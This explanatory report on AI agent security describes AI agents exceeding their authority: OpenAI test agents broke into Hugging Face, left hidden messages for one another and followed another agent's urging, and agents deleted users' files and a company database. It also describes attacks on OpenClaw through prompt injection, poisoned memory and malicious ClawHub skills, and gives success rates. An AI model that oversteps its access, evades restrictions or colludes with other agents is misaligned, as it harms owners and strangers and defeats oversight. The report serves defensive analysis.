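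The public competition came closer to being an independent test than Trajectory Labs' evaluation did. The UK and US government institutes took part, but several of the companies whose models were attacked did too.

### OpenClaw's weaknesses in tests

OpenClaw exposes more to attackers than a coding agent does. To act for its owner, it needs keys for the language model, logins for other services and access to local files. It also has a long-term memory, and owners can extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes programs written by strangers.

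Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, running each on a fresh virtual machine. The attacker was either a person allowed to message the agent or someone who had written a skill the owner installed. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. Seven worked on IronClaw and seven on Nanobot, although some attacks didn't apply to those two. OpenClaw was the only agent on which the attacker could steal stored credentials or overwrite the agent's own program. It doesn't use a sandbox by default, and Pirch and colleagues found that a correctly built one blocked such attacks.

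Most of these tests used an open-weight model, so a stronger model might refuse more often. Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most of the attacks still worked, though some needed rewording.

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), by contrast, only 19.42% of attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. The rates for five products derived from OpenClaw ranged from 16.02% to 54.85%. The two results for OpenClaw don't conflict, because Pirch and colleagues chose attacks aimed at specific missing protections and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Attack success rates depend so heavily on which attacks the testers include that figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

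Many of OpenClaw's problems are ordinary software bugs that a better language model wouldn't fix. By May 2026 the public registry of software vulnerabilities listed more than 100 in OpenClaw, five of them critical. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let a web link make OpenClaw send its access token to another server without asking the user. Anyone who received the token could take over the installation and run programs on the owner's machine.

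Some owners also leave OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of such panels in a cursory search. A visitor to a misconfigured panel could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, and could change what the owner saw.

Later counts are much higher, though they are hard to reconcile. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, over 30,000 with serious security risks and over 15,000 that an attacker could take over through known flaws. But a paper from April put the total number of installations at just over 220,000. OpenClaw may have grown that much by August, or the counts may measure different things. None of them measures how many installations attackers broke into.

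Users' reports give a rough picture of what goes wrong. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 bug reports tagged as security problems. They kept the 162 posts and 180 bug reports that described concrete concerns, and assigned them 521 labels from a standard list of software weaknesses. The most common labels involved poor access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution of commands. They didn't verify that attackers could exploit these weaknesses, so the labels don't represent confirmed vulnerabilities or attacks.

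### Poisoning an agent's memory

Persistent memory lets a single successful injection affect many later tasks. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files of a Mac Mini. The researchers planted false information in one of three places: the agent's memory, the files that define its identity and rules, or its skills. Later, usually in a new session, they sent a request that could trigger one of 12 harmful actions, such as an unauthorized refund or a leak of private data. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

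| Model | Nothing planted | Skills | Memory | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 75.4% |

The agents took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average even when nobody had tampered with them (first column). False memories raised the average to 74.4%. A false memory that the owner routinely refunds certain customers, for example, could make an unauthorized refund look like normal business. The models accepted at least 87.5% of the false memories.

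The experiment measures what happens after an attacker's text reaches the agent. A test program sent the prompts through Telegram, which owners use to give OpenClaw orders. An agent might be more suspicious of the same text in a stranger's email. The researchers also wrote all the cases themselves, with only 12 harmful outcomes.

The best of several defenses tested on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model, was a security checklist that the agent went through before acting. It cut the success rate of attacks through memory to 17.5% and of attacks through identity files to 9.2%. Attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a skill can contain a program that runs without the model reading it.

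Another defense was an instruction to wait for the owner's approval before changing the agent's memory or identity files. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate ones also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The agents were refusing almost all changes, malicious and legitimate alike. In ordinary use, the owner could approve the legitimate changes but would have to review every change, which carries the same risk of approval fatigue as reviewing shell commands.

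### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest recorded campaign against OpenClaw's users used malicious skills. In late January 2026, the company Koi Security began checking ClawHub, the main public site for sharing skills. On February 1 it disclosed a coordinated attack now known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5 investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account. The skills installed programs that stole model keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs and Windows computers.

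The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. This was easy on ClawHub, where a person needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an apparently useful task. This old trick for spreading malware doesn't depend on fooling the model with clever wording. It works especially well on an agent with system-level access, which can do the installation itself with the user's permissions.

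The totals vary widely because researchers count differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand. That total counts renamed copies separately and excludes skills that the scanner flagged but the researchers didn't have time to review. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 skills, leaving 193, and judged 148 of those malicious. In another collection, they agreed with the malicious label for only 95 of 157 skills. They judged the rest harmless, risky but not malicious, or unclear.

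The number of victims is even harder to establish. A published skill harms nobody until someone installs it, and the attackers had faked the download counts that might have shown how many people did. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of OpenClaw's security, cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerable skill may be badly written rather than malicious.

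Sites that share skills now scan them, but malicious ones still get through. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills from a search of seven sites, 262 of them on three sites that already had security checks. Nearly 90% of the 400 stole data.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,147 skills. The best scanner overall missed 7% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. On a site with 100,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would catch 93 malicious skills but also flag about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 69 would be correct. One scanner that ClawHub uses issued warnings against installing 45.8% of the site's skills, which gives users little reason to heed them.

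Many of the false alarms came from scanners that flagged sensitive actions, such as reading a password, without considering whether the skill needed them. A skill that manages a calendar, for example, has to log in to it. Some of the misses resemble those of auto mode's reviewer, in that the scanner's model detected the malicious behavior but underrated its severity or dismissed it.

An attacker can also rewrite a malicious skill until it works. Zhang and colleagues used their program to search for effective variants of ten malicious skills. The program found them for nine of the skills when OpenClaw ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and for all ten when it ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. These tests don't show how often ClawHavoc's skills worked on the people who installed them.

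### Recorded attacks through coding agents

A prompt injection in early 2026 reached real users indirectly. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, had set up an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, and anyone could start the agent by filing a report. According to Krebs on Security, which cites the security company grith.ai, an attacker filed a report on January 28 with an instruction in its title to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update.

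The update installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The owners' agents hadn't read anything hostile, so neither a careful user nor a robust model on those computers would have prevented the installation. The weak point was the company's agent for sorting reports, which read text from strangers and could also install software, an ability that sorting reports shouldn't normally require.

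A case from October came closer to a direct attack on a user's coding agent. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name for project instructions, and this one contained an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. The account comes from a company that sells protection. In its own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

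This attack would have required only a file in the Downloads folder, where most people let files pile up, and an agent started there with permission to install software. David advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Google also searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of webpages, for planted instructions. Most of the apparent cases it found were harmless examples in research papers, security articles and teaching material. The search did not cover social media, which Google left for a separate study.

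The number of pages that Google classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A relative increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, and a planted instruction isn't evidence that any agent followed it. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which made a similar search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

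The shortage of confirmed victims may mean that attackers still find spreading fake software easier and more profitable than misleading a model. It may also mean that these attacks are hard to notice. People will probably complain if their files disappear, but if an agent forwards a key and then returns an ordinary summary of their email, they may never connect a later break-in with the message that caused it.

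## Incident reports of damage without an outside attacker

Agents have also destroyed data when nobody was trying to mislead them. In several cases, an agent cleaning up after its own work deleted data it had mistaken for temporary files. Most accounts come from the people who lost the data, often without independent confirmation.

### Home directories deleted by GPT-5.6

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings. He had given Codex a cleanup task, using the GPT-5.6 Sol model in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex had started a second agent to review the work. This agent got the value of a variable called HOME wrong and ran a command to delete the whole home directory. Shumer stopped the command,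 but most of the files were already gone. It is unclear from the entry whether he recovered them.

These details come from Shumer alone, but OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted other users' files in a similar way. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team and had investigated "a handful of reports". The HOME environment variable normally stores the path to the user's home directory. The model tried to set it to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

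Developers sometimes point HOME to a temporary folder so that a program they are testing won't touch their own settings, then delete the folder afterwards. Suppose an agent changes HOME in one shell and runs the deletion in a new one. The new shell starts with the original value, so the command to delete the folder named in HOME, which would have been correct in the first shell, deletes the user's documents. This example is more detailed than Sottiaux's explanation. If the agent had stored the temporary location under a new variable name, the same mistake would usually have deleted nothing.

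Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often in full access mode, with the sandbox and automated review both off. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about the July reports, claims that every reported deletion happened in that mode. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much more dangerous full access is, because nobody has published the share of Codex sessions that use it. A better argument that full access is more dangerous is that Codex's usual sandbox would have blocked an attempt to delete the home directory, whatever led the model to try it.

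OpenAI promised to change the standing instructions Codex gives the model, steer more users toward safer settings and add other safeguards. Sottiaux considered the behavior unacceptable even for users who had deliberately turned the protections off. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that the company later dealt with the problem, and also attributes it to the reuse of variables such as HOME in cleanup commands.

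A fix for HOME wouldn't prevent every deletion reported that month. Three days after Shumer's accident, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his production database, which his live software depended on. He said the model had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests", which suggests the cause was a poor choice of test rather than a mishandled variable.

Users had reported similar losses before GPT-5.6. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's post from March, describes files vanishing from the desktop and several project folders while GPT-5.4 worked on one project in full access mode. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, recounts a December 2025 Reddit post by a user who asked Claude's command-line tool to clean up an old project and lost a whole home directory. GPT-5.6 may still have been worse than its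 predecessor. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI reported that in simulated use GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data.

### 48,000 files on the other side of a link

In September 2026 an agent deleted about 48,000 files it was not supposed to touch, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A developer had asked it to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of the work but still had to rebuild a testing environment, which required clearing out the old one.

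The old environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. Removing a junction doesn't harm the files it links to. But the agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them and deleted the developer's live working files. The deletion took less than two minutes, at an average of at least 400 files a second.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, so badly that the developer couldn't recover the history. Git normally keeps this record inside the project, so a deletion that reaches the whole project can remove the record too. Other developers on Reddit criticized the lack of a copy on another machine.

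SC Media UK summarizes a TechRadar article and doesn't name the developer, the agent or the permission setting, so this is a second-hand account of one person's report. The mistake is easy to reproduce, though, since any program that deletes folders without checking for links can make it. The agent must also have had permission to delete files well outside the testing environment.

### A company database deleted in nine seconds

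PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours over a weekend. Its customers lost access to their records, and the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later.

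According to Crane, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine coding task he had given it. It then deleted the storage volume that held the database, apparently to fix the mismatch. The agent must have had access to a credential that allowed this, although a routine coding task hardly needs permission to delete a live database.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and got what he called a written confession. It listed the safety rules the agent had broken and included the line "you never asked me to delete anything." These rules were probably instructions in the agent's prompt, because a technical block would have stopped the deletion. The confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked about its earlier actions will produce a plausible answer from the text in its context, whether or not that answer describes what led to them.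 A log of the commands and their output would be better evidence.

Mallett's article also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is a separate company that uses Anthropic's models among others. The error doesn't affect Crane's account, but it could lead readers to blame the wrong company's permission settings.

### A television season and two explanations

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, a month before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent was to blame. According to their account, as summarized in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company gave an agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the agent deleted the whole project, destroying hundreds of days of work.

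TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know of any AI involvement. After investigating, it blamed the loss on "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. By October 19 the broadcaster was openly denying the reports about an agent (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

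Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 had an interest in a simple explanation, so neither account is conclusive. But a named company that has investigated is usually a better source than anonymous people whose role nobody has described. Until somebody produces a log, this incident shouldn't count as an accident caused by an agent.

Both sides agree that the edit was permanently lost. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reports that the backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. For anyone deciding how to protect files from an agent, the failed backup matters more than who deleted the original.

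### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Request | Damaging step | Loss | Recovery | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's Mac | A cleanup task | Deleting the home directory | Most of the files in it | None reported | Shumer; OpenAI confirmed similar cases |
| Stock-options software | Repairs and a new testing environment | Following links out of the old environment | About 48,000 files | Git history lost for good | An unnamed developer, through the press |
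| PocketOS | A routine task | Deleting a database volume | Customer records and bookings | Data back after two days | The company's founder |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Unknown | Disputed | The finished edit | New edit from raw footage | Anonymous sources; TV4 denies AI was involved |

In Shumer's case and the stock-options case, the deletion would have been sensible if the name had referred to what the agent assumed. An agent writes commands containing names, such as HOME or a folder name, and the operating system determines what they refer to only when the command runs. Before deleting anything, the agent could look up the full location, count the files and inspect a few of them. If a supposedly temporary folder contains family photos, or tens of thousands of files the agent never created, it is probably the wrong one.

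The PocketOS incident fits this pattern less well. By Crane's account, the agent took a drastic step to get past an obstacle, which is more an overeager action than an honest mistake. The agent may also have been wrong about what the volume contained, but the published account doesn't make this clear.

In all three accidents that clearly involved an agent, its permissions were much broader than the job required, so nothing outside the model prevented the loss when the agent acted on a wrong assumption.

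Watching the screen gave little protection. Shumer stopped the command but still lost most of his files, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

What the owners lost in the end depended mainly on whether they had a working copy. In the earlier example, a good backup reduced the damage from a wiped disk from $20,000 to $500. That assumed the backup always works. If it fails one time in ten, the expected damage is

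*0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,450*,

nearly five times as much. An owner who has never tried to restore anything doesn't know whether the chance of failure is one in ten or one in a thousand. PocketOS's experience also shows that getting the data back doesn't undo the outage in the meantime.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI companies run agents on a large scale and keep records of what the agents do, so they can report incidents that an ordinary user might never notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described four kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on the tool it uses to fetch webpages. Some of the websites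 belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In the best-known case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that involved inventing example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing listed on the site.

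According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7. The agent had sent it 81 days earlier. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, so the practical harm was small. A more convincing tip might have got past the spam filter and wasted detectives' time, or raised a family's hopes.

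Anthropic calls most of the behavior in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip fits this description poorly, because filling in forms was close to what the agent had been asked to do. The agent's mistake seems to have been treating a live police form as practice material. In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

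Some of the conditions were unusual. An ordinary user wouldn't send an agent to random websites to make up things to do, and a person who had asked for help with a police form would probably have noticed what was about to be sent. But the report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) lists ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. It also reports Anthropic's view that tasks that spelled out the target, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though Anthropic points out that people give agents vague tasks every day. In Qu and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Code stopped overstepping when the request stated the limits, which supports the case for clearer tasks.

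Sending the tip didn't require system-level access. Any agent that can use a website could have done it, even from an empty virtual machine. Isolating an agent from the user's files therefore doesn't protect strangers the agent can reach online. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic afterwards turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

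### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious incident of this kind, during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents were stuck and looked for solutions elsewhere.

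The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and got into accounts or environments at two other services. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

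There had been warning signs for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first message for other agents during training | Nothing recorded |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
| June 27 | Used the messages to move through the network | A monitoring alert reached on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
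| July 4 | Overloaded a shared system until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the system and resumed testing |
| July 10–12 | Found Hugging Face credentials and broke in | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 16 | Still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| July 19 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests; it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

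The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after the first forbidden internet access and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The problem was more a failure to connect the signals than a lack of them. The people who handled the July outage lacked information held by the team that had seen the messages in May, and the repair cleared the messages without anyone in charge understanding what they had been for.

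Agents that couldn't finish their tasks were the main source of trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved these agents' scores.

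Training may have encouraged this. During one training run, some models received rewards after getting around broken or missing tools in ways nobody intended, and the rate of such attempts rose. The agents also influenced one another. One paused after writing that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

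These tests differed from ordinary products in ways that made a break-in much more likely. The agents were assigned to hack something, and most of the attack came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI hadn't applied the instructions, automated review and other safeguards that come with its products. When it later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the product's harness and instructions cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction can still leave a real risk. For example, it would lower a break-in rate of 10% to one run in 1,000.

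OpenAI also ran its automated review on records of the incident and found that the review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but they come from reviewing a known attack, and OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its investigation methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted home directories on users' computers the same month, also played a smaller part in the attack by copying private test data to a public page.

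The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent review, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and how they responded, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### Why incidents can't be turned into a rate

A single well-documented accident can prove that something is possible. The stock-options case shows that a project's history can disappear along with the project, and the PocketOS case shows that written rules don't reliably stop a deletion. Such reports also reveal mechanisms that testers hadn't thought of, and show that accidents can be at least as bad as the ones reported.

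They don't show how often accidents happen, because people rarely post about an agent that cleaned up a folder and left everything else alone. The number of public reports depends on three quantities:

*reports = sessions × accident rate × share of accidents that people report*

Suppose there are 20 public reports of wiped disks. The accident rate behind them could differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on the number of sessions and the share of victims who go public. If there were 10 million sessions and one victim in ten went public, there were 200 accidents, or one in every 50,000 sessions. If there were 1 million sessions and one victim in a hundred went public, there were 2,000 accidents, or one in every 500 sessions.

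Publicity also increases the number of reports. Shumer's post about his Mac had 4.5 million views, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database. After a post like that, people who have lost files are more likely to suspect the agent and to say so in public. The cluster of reports in mid-July alone therefore doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 caused more deletions than earlier models. OpenAI's comparison in simulated use is better evidence, because it gave GPT-5.6 and an earlier model the same kind of test.

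Counting articles would be even less reliable, because the AI Incident Database links four articles to Shumer's accident, and some of them also discuss Lemos's database, which has a separate entry. The press may also blame an agent for something it perhaps didn't do, as in the television case. The opposite error is probably common too, since someone who finds a file missing weeks later may blame themselves or a faulty disk.

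Companies can better estimate how often incidents happen when they search all their records, but they still have to decide what to divide the number of incidents by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests run by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

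Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth case that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. That lowers the rate to about one in 120 million. The larger search suggests the problem was not widespread at Anthropic, but most of those transcripts came from situations where a break-in was hardly possible. Neither rate applies to a person using an agent on a laptop.

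The fourth case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so even a company with complete records can overlook a serious incident for months. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

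Routine monitoring produces less publicized but more useful numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorization in less than 0.0002%. At a rate just under 0.01%, an agent that produces 1,000 responses a day would still get around restrictions about once every ten days. Most of these actions would probably be harmless, but the monitoring counts only those it recognizes, so the actual rates could be higher.

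### What an irreversible action is

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appear irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. Most such emails are what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents' actions go wrong, although it is sometimes the nearest thing to a base rate in discussions of these accidents.

To get from one to the other, we would need to know how often irreversible actions are mistakes. If one in 1,000 were, the result would be

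*0.008 × 0.001 = 0.000008*,

or eight harmful and irreversible actions per million tool calls. An agent making 1,000 calls a day would then cause one about every 125 days. The assumed error rate is only an illustration, because Anthropic didn't measure it.

Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so many coding tasks would include none and some office tasks would include dozens. Anthropic sampled individual calls and couldn't link them into sessions, so its data can't show how irreversible calls are distributed across tasks.

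The sample also isn't representative of agents with full access to someone's computer. It dates from late 2025 and early 2026 and gives more weight to software that makes many calls. Some of the riskier actions were probably tests with no real consequences. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, though Anthropic thinks this may be an overestimate.

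Another problem is that Claude classified each call by how it looked in context. The command that deleted Shumer's files was supposed to remove a temporary folder, and the agent in the stock-options case was supposed to be clearing out an old testing environment. A classifier that accepted those descriptions could have put both deletions in the 99.2% that seemed reversible. It also couldn't tell whether the owner had a working backup, which determines whether the owner loses an afternoon or the whole project to the same deletion.

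## What restricting access prevents and what it costs

Restricting an agent's access blocks dangerous actions that need that access, even when nobody recognizes the danger. It also blocks harmless work that needs the same access, so every restriction leads to extra setup time, interruptions or unfinished tasks.

### Updating a bakery's website

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to add an autumn menu to the shop's website and publish it. The menu is in a document from an outside caterer. The owner's laptop also holds customer orders, saved passwords and tax records, but the job requires very little of this:

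- **Files:** the website's folder, which the agent has to change, and the menu, which it only has to read.
- **Network addresses:** the company that runs the model, the registry that supplies the site's code libraries, and the service that hosts the site.
- **Credentials:** one that can publish this website.

If the agent runs from the owner's account without restrictions, it could delete the customer orders by mistake, and instructions planted in the menu could make it send the saved passwords to a stranger. Each row of the table adds one restriction and keeps the earlier ones, except that the container replaces the separate account.

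| Arrangement | What a mistake could still damage | What planted text could still do | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own account | Anything the owner can change | Leak anything the owner can read | No setup |
| A separate account that shares only the two sets of files | The website and its folder | Leak the website's files and publishing credential | Sharing files and logging in again |
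| A container or virtual machine, with the menu read-only | The website and its folder | The same leak | Preparing the environment |
| A list of allowed addresses | The website and its folder | Leak through an allowed service | Approving each new address |
| A credential that can only save a draft | The draft and the local folder | Put false text or a bad link in the draft | Checking and publishing the page |
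| A tested backup elsewhere | Work since the last backup | The same as before | Storage and practice restores |

As long as the agent is allowed to publish, it can put a wrong price or a link to a stranger's payment page on the live site. Limiting which files and addresses it can access can't prevent that, because its task is to publish. If its credential only lets it save drafts, the owner can check the page before it goes live, but this adds one handoff.

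### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

Running an agent under a separate user account requires no new software. The operating system keeps the agent out of the owner's private files, but the agent normally still has full network access. Alpert prefers cloud environments and virtual machines. They are more annoying to set up, but several agents can work in parallel and everyone on a team gets the same environment.

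A container has its own files but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so it is more strongly separated from the host but takes longer to start. Lighter sandboxes restrict a program running directly on the host.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like Codex's, covers only part of the agent. According to Anthropic, it restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but the file-editing tools, connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. A user can instead run all of Claude Code in a sandbox, but then has to allow access to the folders and network addresses that the program itself needs.

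A sandboxed agent can also make changes that take effect later. If it can write to Claude Code's settings, it could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic's sandbox software blocks writes to several such files. On Linux, however, it lists the files to block when it starts, so it doesn't cover those in a project the agent downloads afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

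Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the problems stronger isolation caused in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic chose a virtual machine because office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any startup failure made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local connectors out, because updates to the virtual machine broke them and some needed other programs on the host.

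Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but that isn't live monitoring. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, so they don't need a virtual machine on the user's computer.

Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. The bakery's owner could make the menu read-only and forbid deletions in the website's folder. The agent then couldn't delete old pages, though it could still ruin one by overwriting it. Anthropic also warns that software must work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. An agent that followed such links destroyed the 48,000 files in September.

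### Allowed addresses and narrow credentials

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. In the earlier example, 200 approvals took 33 minutes and reduced the time savings factor from 4 to 1.9. The same cut would leave 32 approvals, which would take about five minutes, and raise the factor to 3.4. If setting up the sandbox took two hours, the user would recover that time during the fifth such task.

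That calculation assumes all prompts take equally long to answer, but the remaining ones probably take longer because they concern requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic also doesn't report how much time its employees spent on configuration, or whether they finished as many tasks.

A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. If the network is open, a hijacked agent could send out any key it can read. Blocking only the network isn't enough, because an agent with open access to files could change the system in ways that let it escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

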